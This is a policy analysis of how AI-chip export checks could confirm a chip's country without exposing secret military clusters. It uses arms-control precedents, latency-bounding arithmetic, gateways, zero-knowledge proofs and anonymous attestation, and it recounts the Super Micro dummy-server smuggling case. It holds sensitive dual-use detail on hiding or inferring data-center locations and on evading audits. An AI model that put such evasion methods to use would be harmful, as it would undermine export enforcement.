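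The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, used inspections that limited what states had to reveal. One Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without opening the container and seeing the rest of the SS-25's design.

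The sensor was only part of the reason for the agreement. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganization, not military secrets. The severity of the trade-off therefore depended partly on whether political leaders or generals were judging it. Coe and Vaynman have less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, because few internal Soviet records are available.

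### Did inspections in Iraq help choose bombing targets?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. More than 7,000 inspectors worked for it over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors.

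Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The security office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal protection, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors couldn't rule out weapons at these sites without learning how he was guarded, and almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved such a site. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

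Saddam had good reason to fear the inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In December 1998, after UNSCOM's head reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Arkin (1999) reported in *Desert Fox Delivery* that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders used to target them. Arkin, a defense analyst, had the target list and had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Of the 100 targets, 49 were palaces, secret police, guard units and other parts of the regime, and only 13 were weapons facilities.

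Other accounts support Arkin's, some more strongly than others. In *Operation DESERT FOX*, an article in a US Air Force journal, Conversino (2005) says that planners benefited from UNSCOM's information on Iraq's weapons and security forces. He cites Arkin on other points, so this may not be independent confirmation. Åke Sellström, a former inspector, said that the United States and its allies had bombed some sites just a week after they were inspected (NZ Herald). Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections, including to track Saddam's movements (The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*). He had left before Desert Fox, so his account supports the charge of spying more than the claim that inspections informed Desert Fox's targeting. Iraq also made the targeting claim, in a 2002 letter to the UN that enclosed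 Dagbladet's article about Ekéus, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002), but it had an obvious interest in doing so.

This evidence makes it very likely that information from inspections helped planners choose targets, but it doesn't show how many of the 100 they would have missed otherwise. American aircraft had already bombed some of the sites in 1991, including Saddam's quarters at Radwaniyah, near Baghdad. Much of the new information seems to have been about what was inside known complexes, such as which building housed which guard battalion. A timing check wouldn't reveal that much detail, but a chip registry with street addresses and users would come closer.

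Coe and Vaynman note that a third party can in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. UNSCOM was supposed to serve the whole United Nations, but it came to rely on American spying technology. By 1998 it was using an eavesdropping system that only a few Americans, British, Australians and New Zealanders could fully access. An international body that held chip locations would also face the risk of member states placing spies on its staff.

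### What better monitoring technology can and can't fix

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) considers states that agree to keep a certain weapon off their military bases. To prove that the weapon is absent, they have to reveal where the bases are, which gives an enemy a list of targets. A better sensor can't solve this, because the same information that proves compliance also creates the danger.

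A treaty requiring chips to stay at declared addresses would have this problem, but an export check that verified only which country a chip was in would not.

Monitors may also pick up information they don't need, and technology can help limit this. Vaynman looks for "demonstrable control", meaning that the monitored state can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit was respected. That state can decide where a human inspector goes, but not what the inspector notices or remembers. A mounted camera is better because its resolution and line of sight can be fixed in advance. Drones are worse because they can easily change course, and the state flying them would have to reveal secret technology to prove they hadn't.

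By this standard, a timing check does well during data collection. The method is public, and a host could log every message between its chips and the landmarks. But the host can't control what the verifier later infers by comparing years of delays with satellite images and sales records. Vaynman expected AI to make this worse, because states once had a fairly good idea of what they needed to hide, but a state whose rival can use AI to combine many sources can't tell which seemingly harmless detail will expose it. AI has become far more capable since Vaynman wrote in 2021, so this concern has probably grown.

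### States that did disclose their sites

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. Baker, who later led the RAND study on layers of verification, argues that worries about disclosing data center locations would be manageable, because states had similar or worse worries in nuclear arms control and still adopted a monitoring system that worked.

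Nearly all states have told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) where their civil nuclear facilities are. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research center on nuclear disarmament.

Washington and Moscow disclosed places much more sensitive than data centers. Under the INF Treaty, START and New START, they told each other where they based their treaty-limited missiles and other delivery systems, updated the lists and let inspectors in. The inspectors mostly counted and measured. In New START inspections, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

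States took decades to get that far. Moscow rejected inspections under SALT I because it feared espionage. It accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range missiles, which mattered more, a few years later. IAEA inspections also began small, with research reactors, and later covered all declared nuclear facilities in a state. Baker therefore recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that governments can expand. Another 2026 article based on past treaties, from the Alva Myrdal Centre, likewise suggests that less intrusive measures are the easiest to transfer to AI.

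The IAEA example is less reassuring for a secret cluster than it seems, because states mostly declared sites they had little reason to hide. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the agency's standard agreements. Iraq ran part of its weapons program in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think access to those bases would have given the United States valuable targeting information.

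The exchange of missile base locations is a stronger precedent, because each side gave its list to the country most likely to attack it. But each side also received the other's list, whereas a country hosting the chips would not receive one under the Chip Security Act.

States also can't undo a disclosure when relations get worse. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, but the United States and Russia still know where each other's bases are.

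### How far data centers resemble missile bases

Washington and Moscow could share the addresses of their bases partly because neither could use them to disarm the other. Even if one side had destroyed every listed base, the other could have retaliated from submarines at sea. A data center can't move or retaliate, and the drone strikes of 2026 showed how easily an attacker can disable one. A government can keep copies of its AI models elsewhere and spread its chips over several sites, but one that can afford only a single military cluster would lose most of its capacity in one attack. Fear of retaliation may still protect the cluster if the government has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, though most states that buy American chips have no nuclear weapons of their own.

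Daley also sees a difference in incentives. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both governments accepted that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. The leader in AI has less reason to accept a similar balance if its lead might become a lasting monopoly.

Data centers also mix civil and military work more than missile bases do. Daley describes how Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its building may contain valuable trade secrets. Daley puts large AI clusters in between, because they are large industrial sites but may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips.

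The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argues that arms control was never built for a general-purpose capability like AI. That is a serious objection to a treaty limiting AI, but it has less force against an export check, which only has to establish where the chips are. Unlike a missile base, a data center can mix military and civilian use. If the check measures only timing, this mix can even protect the host, because a defense ministry's rented chips look like any others in the building.

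The biggest difference is what rivals already know. Vaynman points out that inspections don't create a vulnerability by revealing a base's location if satellite images already show it. That applies to a gigawatt data center, but disclosing the address of a 5-megawatt military cluster would reveal a site that rivals probably hadn't found by satellite. Such a cluster is more like Saddam's palaces or Iran's military bases, where Iraq and Iran resisted inspections, than the missile bases in Baker's precedent.

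### Separating the proof from the secret

Daley proposes that any AI monitoring system meet a requirement called "filterability". The system should be able to show that a state is complying without exposing the state's secrets, and the state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not be enough.

The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory is an early example of a check that limits what inspectors learn. It let the Americans find out whether a missile was an SS-20 without learning the SS-25's technical details, though the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed. The equivalent for chips would be a check that showed only whether a chip was in a permitted country.

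Daley wants technical experts to test how much information such a system leaks when a verifier repeats its questions and combines the answers with other data. Even if a filter hid the location of the intelligence service's 10,000 chips and each chip sent only a separately signed "yes" every month, the verifier could still tell from the pattern of replies when the cluster started up or went offline.

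Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether filterability can work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a complete system that an intelligence agency is trying to defeat. Some leakage is unavoidable, and no agreement can stop a government from drawing conclusions from its own satellites and spies.

A filter can also make a verifier less certain that the other side is complying. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears espionage provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Joint technical tests before negotiations might slow the cycle, but scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban.

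Even good technical checks can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and their instruments couldn't determine how many inspections were enough. The treaty the two governments signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the only kind that needed the inspections.

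## Can a chip prove which country it is in and nothing more?

A chip can come close to proving only which country it is in. Its owner can delay its replies to a landmark so that they are fast enough to rule out a forbidden country but too slow to show how near the chip is. Each reply also reveals a network address, the chip's identity and which landmark received it, and repeated checks can reveal more over time. Each of these leaks has a plausible remedy, but nobody appears to have combined the remedies in a system for AI chips.

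### A test with a yes-or-no answer

Designers of wireless devices already use a test of this kind, called distance bounding. The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge and accepts the device only if the correct reply arrives before a deadline. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) presents it as a defense against relay attacks, in which someone passes messages between two distant devices to make them seem close together. According to *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014), the test sets a secure upper limit on how far away the device can be, even if its owner tries to cheat.

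For an export check, suppose a landmark is r km from the nearest forbidden territory. A message to a chip in that territory and back would have to travel at least 2r. If no signal can go faster than v, the reply can't arrive sooner than 2r/v, so a chip is outside the forbidden territory whenever its round-trip time t satisfies

t < 2r / v

This is IAPS's coverage rule, rearranged to give a deadline instead of a distance. A late reply doesn't prove where the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location unless its reply rules that out.

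In an invented example, a landmark is 800 km from the nearest forbidden territory. The deadline for a reply is about 5.3 ms, the time light in a vacuum takes to travel the 1,600 km round trip at 300 km per ms. The intelligence service with 10,000 chips in an unmarked building answers in 2.5 ms and passes, but its reply also reveals that the chips are within 375 km of the landmark, which is more than the verifier needed to know. That circle covers about 442,000 square km, slightly less than Sweden. If the service had waited until just before the deadline, the verifier would have learned only that the chips were within 800 km, an area of about 2 million square km, slightly larger than Mexico.

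A foreign intelligence service would draw a smaller circle than the export official. The official has to allow for a cheater using a radio link, which is faster than fiber, but a spy can assume that the signal went through fiber at 200 km per ms. A chip that answers in 5.3 ms is then at most 530 km away. That circle still covers about 880,000 square km, compared with 196,000 for the prompt reply.

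The same arithmetic limits which honest chips can pass. The table ignores the time a chip needs to sign its reply.

| Landmark to forbidden territory | Deadline | Farthest site that can pass, straight fiber | Farthest site if the cable is 50% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.33 ms | 33 km | 22 km |
| 200 km | 1.33 ms | 133 km | 89 km |
| 800 km | 5.33 ms | 533 km | 356 km |
| 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | 1,333 km | 889 km |

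The first row roughly matches Seoul, which is about 50 km from North Korea. Any chip that passes the check there must be in or near the city, no matter how long its owner delays the reply. If signing takes a third of a millisecond, no chip can pass.

The verifier can't fix this by adding time for signing. If it allowed an extra millisecond and a cheater could sign almost instantly, their chip could be 150 km farther away than the test assumed. Wireless devices have the same problem on a much smaller scale. *Low-power Distance Bounding* describes a system that needed about 100 nanoseconds to process a challenge, so a cheater could be at most 15 meters farther away than the system measured.

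How much a test reveals also depends heavily on which territory is forbidden. A test that a chip is "not in China" can use a landmark thousands of kilometers from China and reveal very little about the chip's location. To prove with one landmark that a chip is in Malaysia, the verifier has to measure r to Malaysia's nearest border. A landmark 120 km from that border would have a deadline of 0.8 ms, and only chips within 80 km of the landmark could pass. A host state that wants to keep its sites secret should therefore prefer proving that its chips are outside a particular country to proving that they are inside its own.

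In IAPS's Osaka example, officials might be tempted to use information beyond the reply time. Assuming the signal traveled at fiber speed, the Tokyo chip's reply time ruled out China but not North Korea. IAPS sets North Korea aside because it is barely connected to the internet and a message from there would probably have a suspicious address and route. That is sensible, but it relies on information that a secretive host state would want to withhold. If the verifier assumed vacuum speed instead, the same reply time would allow a distance of 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai, so the honest chip would fail the check.

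### Answering late on purpose

Deliberate delays can mislead a system that estimates a chip's position. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A deadline test isn't vulnerable to this, because added delay can only make a chip more likely to fail. The verifier can therefore let owners add as much delay as they like.

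In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can certify what the chip does. They suggest that such a device could delay its replies so that the measurement only just confirms that the chip is in the expected region.

The owner doesn't need special hardware or anyone's permission for this. The intelligence service could program its own router to hold every reply for 2.7 ms, so that a 2.5 ms reply arrives after 5.2 ms. It would want to leave some margin before the deadline, since a late reply counts against it.

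The added delay has to be fixed. If it were random, a verifier that kept only the fastest of many replies would eventually get one with almost no delay added, and would then know nearly as much about the chip's location as if there were no added delay at all.

If several landmarks time the same chip, a fixed wait may not hide where the chip is. Suppose three landmarks would normally get replies in 2.5, 4.0 and 4.6 ms, and the owner adds 0.7 ms to each. The landmarks now record 3.2, 4.7 and 5.3 ms, but the gaps between these times are unchanged, and they show how much closer the chip is to one landmark than to another. With enough landmarks, the verifier could calculate the wait and subtract it, much as a GPS receiver uses a fourth satellite to correct its own clock. To prevent this, the owner would have to set a separate wait for each landmark, so that every reply arrived close to that landmark's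 deadline, or answer only one landmark.

A delayed reply will also look suspicious unless the rules expressly allow it, so the rules for an in-country test would have to treat a reply just before the deadline the same as an instant one.

### Hiding the network address

None of this helps if the reply comes from an address that identifies the site. Providers register internet addresses in blocks, and public databases link many of these addresses to a city. The verifier can also trace a message's route, and the names of the routers along it often include city abbreviations. Or it could send an ordinary ping to the router in front of the cluster. If that router answered at once, the verifier would get the 2.5 ms measurement that the service had tried to hide.

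Current proposals encourage verifiers to look at this information. O'Gara and colleagues recommend route traces, address databases and records from internet providers as extra evidence, and the unsigned proposal built on the IAPS paper adds that officials could consult the providers directly. These are good ways to catch a smuggler, but they are also the first methods a foreign intelligence service would try to find a sensitive data center.

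One remedy is a shared national gateway. Every chip in the country would send its replies through it, so landmarks would receive only the gateway's address. The gateway could also delay the replies, and do so better than each site could. Suppose a round trip between landmark and gateway takes 1.3 ms. The gateway records when each challenge arrives, forwards it to the chip, and releases the signed reply exactly 3.7 ms after the challenge arrived. The landmark then records 5.0 ms for every chip in the country whose reply reaches the gateway within those 3.7 ms, whether the chip is at a university with eight chips or a military base with 4,000.

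The verifier wouldn't need to trust the gateway. The gateway doesn't have the chips' keys, so it can't sign a reply for them. It also can't make a signal travel faster, so a smuggler who used it to relay messages from a chip in a forbidden country would miss the deadline.

The host state would have to trust the gateway's operator completely, because the operator would see the real address of every secret site in the scheme. A government could run the gateway itself, but the logs would then contain the addresses of its own clusters, and a foreign agency might find one government server easier to hack than dozens of sites. The gateway also can't help a site that has no outside connection. The design is simple and uses ordinary network equipment, but there is no public sign that anyone has tried it with AI chips.

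### Fewer landmarks and fewer questions

Avellar and Grunewald propose that each chip contact its nearest landmark, which could record the result. If a country has landmarks in 12 cities, a record of which landmark a chip contacted is almost a record of the chip's city.

With a single distant landmark for the whole country, that record would reveal nothing new. The country would need good cables and would have to be far from forbidden territory, because chips can pass only if they are within about two-thirds of r. The verifier would also have to protect the landmark very well, because an attacker who took it over could report any time they chose. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks in a system could shift a machine's apparent location by about 700 km.

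If a verifier uses several landmarks, it learns more about a chip's location each time the chip passes at another one. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and each is 800 km from forbidden territory. A chip that passes at one could be anywhere in a circle of 2 million square km. If it passes at both, it must be in the overlap of about 522,000 square km. The second pass adds nothing to the export check, because the first already showed that the chip was outside the forbidden territory.

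The remedy is to stop after one round of timing. The unsigned proposal instead has the first landmark share the chip's address with others near the chip's claimed location, so that they can time it too. A host state could block those extra landmarks at its firewall, but the verifier might treat that as a refusal to cooperate, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on which landmarks may time the chip.

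They would also have to agree on the deadlines. A verifier that can choose its own deadlines can measure the chip's distance by repeating the yes-or-no test. It could check whether the chip is within 800 km, then within 400 km, then within 200 or 600 km depending on the answer. In principle, ten such tests would give the distance to within 1 km, although detours in the network would make the real result much less precise. Deliberately delaying the replies prevents this. If every reply takes 5.2 ms, the chip fails every test with a shorter deadline however close it is, so the failures don't help the verifier locate it.

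Moving the landmark is harder to defend against. A verifier that rented a server in a different city each month would draw a new circle each time, and the area where the circles overlap would shrink even if every reply arrived just before its deadline. A fixed list of landmarks prevents this. The host can enforce the list by replying only to the servers on it, as long as the verifier can't secretly move a listed server.

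### Who should hold the clock?

The verifier only needs to know whether the chip passed, so the landmark could report only that result and delete the time it measured. O'Gara and colleagues similarly recommend that all chip monitoring mechanisms disclose only narrowly specified data, to as few people as possible. They say privacy concerns are especially relevant to government and military work.

The host state has to believe that the deletion happens. The unsigned proposal suggests running landmarks inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. This proof is meant to show the verifier that nobody has corrupted the measurement, but it could also show the host that the program deletes its timings.

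However, an enclave protects only the program, not the landmark's network connection. Whoever runs the building could attach a device to that connection and record when each message leaves and when the answer comes back. Encryption wouldn't hide those times. A one-bit landmark therefore protects well against later theft but poorly against an operator who wanted the timings from the start. A host that fears the operator has to delay its replies as well.

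The host could run the landmark itself, but then the verifier would have to trust a clock that the suspect controls.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes avoiding the problem by having the chip itself contact the landmark, time the reply and work out where it could be. The chip would then issue a signed statement such as "this device is in an allowable area", without revealing even an approximate position. It might not have to identify itself to the landmark.

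Measuring the time on the chip instead of at the landmark requires much more trust in the chip. The chip needs a key that its owner can't copy in both cases, but to measure the time it also needs a clock that its owner can't slow down, since a slow clock would make a distant landmark seem close. IAPS warns that precise timekeeping on the chip has its own security problems, and suggests relying on the landmark's clock if those prove too difficult to solve.

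The sealed device is still a design, and those who proposed it say several technical problems remain before it would be secure enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that once the device existed, adding a location check would take less than a year. It adds that a strong version of the device would make location checks largely unnecessary, because governments could verify remotely how the chips were being used. An export official who cares only about smuggling has little reason to wait for it.

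### Proving a location without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For location, the secret data is a pair of coordinates, and the statement is that they fall inside a certain border.

*Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) approximates the border of Bavaria with a polygon of 50 corners and presents a program that proves a point is inside or outside it. The method treats the Earth as flat, which is accurate enough for a small region. In *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (2024), Ernstberger and colleagues built proofs that handle decimal numbers the way ordinary computers do. The person making the proof can choose how large a region to reveal.

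Either method could show that a cluster's coordinates are inside a country without revealing them, but neither shows that the coordinates are true. If a smuggler fed in a fake GPS position in Kuala Lumpur, the proof would correctly show that the fake position was in Malaysia. Someone the verifier trusts has to vouch for the coordinates first, and that person would know where a secret cluster is.

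The verifier also can't be allowed to choose the region. In the Bavarian example, the verifier specifies the polygon, so it could cut Bavaria in half, ask which half contains the point, and repeat. Bavaria covers about 70,000 square km, so 16 rounds would narrow the location to about one square km. The owner's software would have to refuse every polygon except the agreed one.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful when combined with timing. In one possible design, a landmark times the chip and gives a signed record of the result to the chip's owner instead of the verifier. The owner then proves that it holds a record, signed by an approved landmark, with a time below that landmark's deadline. The verifier learns that the chip passed, but not how fast it replied or which landmark timed it. A country could then have landmarks in 12 cities without revealing to the verifier which city a chip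 was in. The verifier would include a fresh random number in each request, so that an owner couldn't sell the chips and keep sending an old proof.

The landmark's operator still sees the timings, so this design works only if the operator is independent of the verifier and doesn't share them. If one company or government is both operator and verifier, the proof hides nothing from it. Nvidia's system reportedly estimates locations from delays to servers that Nvidia runs, so sending Nvidia a zero-knowledge proof would be pointless. A landmark run by a neutral state might work better, if both the host and the verifier trusted that state.

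### Hiding which chip is answering

Each AI chip signs its replies with its own key, so a verifier can link all of a chip's replies to each other and to a sales record.

Anonymous group attestation would break that link. The manufacturer gives every chip in a large group a secret credential, and each chip proves that it holds a valid one without showing which. The standard for trusted platform modules, the security chips in many PCs, already includes a version called direct anonymous attestation.

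An export check can't rely on fully anonymous replies, because an owner of 10,000 chips could sell 9,999 of them and have the last one answer 10,000 times. To prevent this, each chip can add a tag to its reply, calculated from the chip's secret and the date of the check. Two replies from one chip in the same check have the same tag, so the verifier can count how many different chips answered. The tags all change in the next check, and the verifier can't match the new ones to the old.

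Anonymous signatures hide more when the group is larger. If the group is a single order of 10,000 chips, the verifier still knows whose chips are answering. If it includes all 200,000 chips in the country, the intelligence service's chips are mixed in with those of banks and universities. But the verifier would see the national count rise from 190,000 to 200,000 when the new cluster came online, and might guess who owns it from the sales records. Anonymous signatures also hide little without a gateway, because chips that always reply from the same address are easy to recognize.

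Anonymous signatures would require the verifier to trust the chips' keys even more, because investigators who suspected a copied key wouldn't know which chip to ask to see, as they would with ordinary signatures. If an owner copied a key out of a chip, a cheap computer in the permitted country could answer in the chip's place while the chip went to China. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. That would stop most smugglers, but perhaps not a state with a specialized laboratory.

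Because keys can be copied, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its hardware fingerprint instead. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It would make cheating harder, but it would work against anonymity, because a fingerprint distinguishes each chip from every other.

The landmark's owner could also refuse to take part in anonymous checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that an authority could ignore any anonymous ping until the chip identified itself. A host state can't force an unwilling verifier to accept anonymous pings, so the export rules or a treaty would have to require it.

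### What engineers have built

Existing location systems for AI chips were built to find chips or catch cheating, and none is known to include the protections described here. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location technology will debut on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented chips produce a certificate that reveals the evidence. They say it lists each landmark used and the delay that landmark recorded, and binds them together so that nobody can alter them later.

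A planned test bed in Europe may show how well such systems resist attack. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing says it will build the equipment and a government-funded institute will try to break it, using a test plan that Lucid can't review in advance. The institute's tests will include faked attestations and hidden network routes. One goal is to detect any unauthorized change in a chip's location. A proof that shows only which country a chip is in should let a verifier notice a move to China but learn nothing about a move between bases in the same country. To test this, a second team could attack the same equipment from the verifier's side and try to work out where the chips are.

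Some parts would be easy to try now. An owner could delay replies with an ordinary router, and a government could set up a gateway for a few hundred chips. Anonymous attestation would probably need the chip maker's help, because the maker issues the credentials.

### Does a delay check reveal where a chip is?

In May 2025, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a delay check would not even reveal "where exactly the chip is". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check would only confirm a chip's approximate region.

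The claim is literally true for the system Burga was describing, which has landmarks in data centers around the world. The best result on a recent AI chip, from Alpay and Alpay's test of a B200, was 44 km from the declared site. Nobody has publicly used ordinary internet delays to identify the building an AI chip is in.

Even when delays can't pick out a building, a spy agency with its own list of suspected sites could use them to rule some out. Alpay and Alpay also compared a chip's delays with 11 decoy data centers. The delays ruled out nine of the decoys and correctly allowed the true site. The decoys were spread around the world, so the test doesn't show how well this would work for a dozen military bases in one country.

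Burga's claim fails when the landmark is close enough. Later in the same month, Bill Foster, one of the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, described his on-site sentinel in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. If a chip signs and returns a challenge in under 10 microseconds, it must be within a mile of the sentinel. Foster thinks a locked-down iPhone connected to the data center's network could serve as the sentinel. The phone would get its position from satellites and could challenge 100,000 chips one at a time. This is also a delay check, and it shows which data center a chip is in.

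Burga's claim therefore holds for a reply to a distant landmark, but not for every delay check the bill would allow. A verifier could rent more servers to reduce the imprecision he relied on. The intelligence service would be safer with a fixed deadline, a distant landmark and a router that always answers late, because the service itself would control the delay.

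## Can sensitive sites be checked without a network signal?

Delaying replies can't help an air-gapped cluster, because its chips never reply. To show that 4,000 chips on a military base haven't gone to China, the host can admit inspectors, install cameras or send some of the chips to a foreign embassy. It can also ask for an exemption. Inspectors and cameras would reveal which base has the chips, but sending chips to an embassy might not.

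### Inspectors on the base

The bill permits periodic on-site audits. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents these audits as protection for air-gapped data centers, but the auditor has to know a data center's location to visit it.

The inspection that Avellar and Grunewald describe would reveal much more than the site's address. Before the visit, the owner submits an inventory with serial numbers, along with a floor plan or rack map. Inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, then upload photographs stamped with the time and coordinates to a BIS database. Anyone who broke into that database would have the site's exact location and pictures of its interior.

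For an export check, an auditor could count the chips, confirm that the building was in a permitted country and report nothing else. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited private auditors do these checks, although no accreditation system exists yet. Even a discreet auditor would know the address, though, and a rival could try to recruit them.

Treaty inspectors might want to see more. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read logs of the chips' activity to check that owners were using them as declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors install security cameras so that nobody could remove declared chips unnoticed. An intelligence service might accept a camera at the loading dock, but it would be unlikely to let inspectors read logs of its work.

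Visitors could also plant a spying device or alter hardware. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn of this risk from people with physical access to data centers shared by American and Chinese companies. As an example, they cite the US government's 2024 closure of a data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, because the facility had Chinese owners and officials feared surveillance. A host state could have the same fear about American inspectors on its own base.

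### The Super Micro dummies

Even if a host accepted all these risks, the inspectors might still see the wrong machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. Two company insiders and a broker allegedly had a Southeast Asian firm order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, then sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes.

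To deceive Super Micro's own compliance team, the group allegedly set up thousands of realistic but non-working dummy servers. The company audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were later displayed for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and a second broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to help move labels and serial-number stickers.

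Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, the other insider has not appeared in court, and the company is not a defendant (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). On December 8, prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the conspirators had worked partly for a company called Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Apart from what Sun has admitted, the prosecutors' claims are still allegations.

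Prosecutors describe the display for the Commerce Department as an attempt to pass the inspection, but don't say whether it worked. An inspector who tried to switch on a dummy would have quickly discovered it was fake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment runs and looking for tampered stickers. They suggest that having a powered-on chip prove its identity by attestation would be a stronger check.

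An air-gapped chip could do this too, because it needs only a cable to the inspector's laptop. At a classified site, the owner might refuse to let an outside laptop connect to the machine. The staff could instead type in the inspector's random challenge and print out the signed reply. But the inspector would then have to watch that machine answer, because otherwise the staff could pass the challenge to a chip in China.

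### Cameras

Permanent monitoring is attractive because it records what happens before inspectors arrive, which is how the warehouse cameras caught people preparing the dummies. Fixed cameras have long been used to monitor nuclear material, and the Alva Myrdal Centre finds that treaty bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. One reason may be that states are more willing to accept a neutral body's cameras than a rival's, though treaty bodies also have permanent staff to run such a system.

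If fixed cameras aren't practical, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an auditor could direct a staff member carrying a camera through the building. The auditor might ask to see inside a certain rack, or have someone hold up a code to show that the video is live.

The owner could replace a real video feed with an AI-generated one. Unscripted requests make this harder, as do cameras that film one another, cameras that carry a cryptographic certificate, and laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment. None of these measures would necessarily expose a dummy server, because a genuine camera could be filming a convincing replica.

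The bigger problem for a secret site is that both kinds of video check include the building's exterior and the camera's coordinates. The feed also has to leave the building in real time, which requires an outside line, and a verifier could use that line's network address and delays to locate the site. The host could remove the coordinates and exterior shots, but the verifier might then be unable to tell a server hall in China from one in Malaysia.

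### Sending chips to an embassy

Officials could check chips without visiting the site by asking the owner to send some of them in. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random from a chip registry and tells the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there check the chips and send them back. A missed deadline leads to further investigation or an on-site audit.

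A chip that arrives in time was probably in the country when the request came, though a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. A smuggler with a courier ready might get one chip back through customs in time, but getting dozens back would be much riskier.

To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established shipper such as FedEx or DHL. That would reveal a secret site's location to the shipper, which would record where it picked up the package. The military could drive the chips to the embassy instead. A truck averaging 60 km per hour covers 1,440 km in a day, so its arrival just before the deadline would reveal very little about where in the country it started. If the country had several US consulates, the military would have to use the same one every time, or its choice would hint at the site's region.

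#### How many requests are enough?

If a share m of an owner's chips is missing and the verifier makes n random requests, the chance P that at least one request is for a missing chip is about

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 requests give 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The smallest number of requests that reaches 95% depends on how much is missing:

| Share of chips missing | Requests for a 95% chance |
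|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

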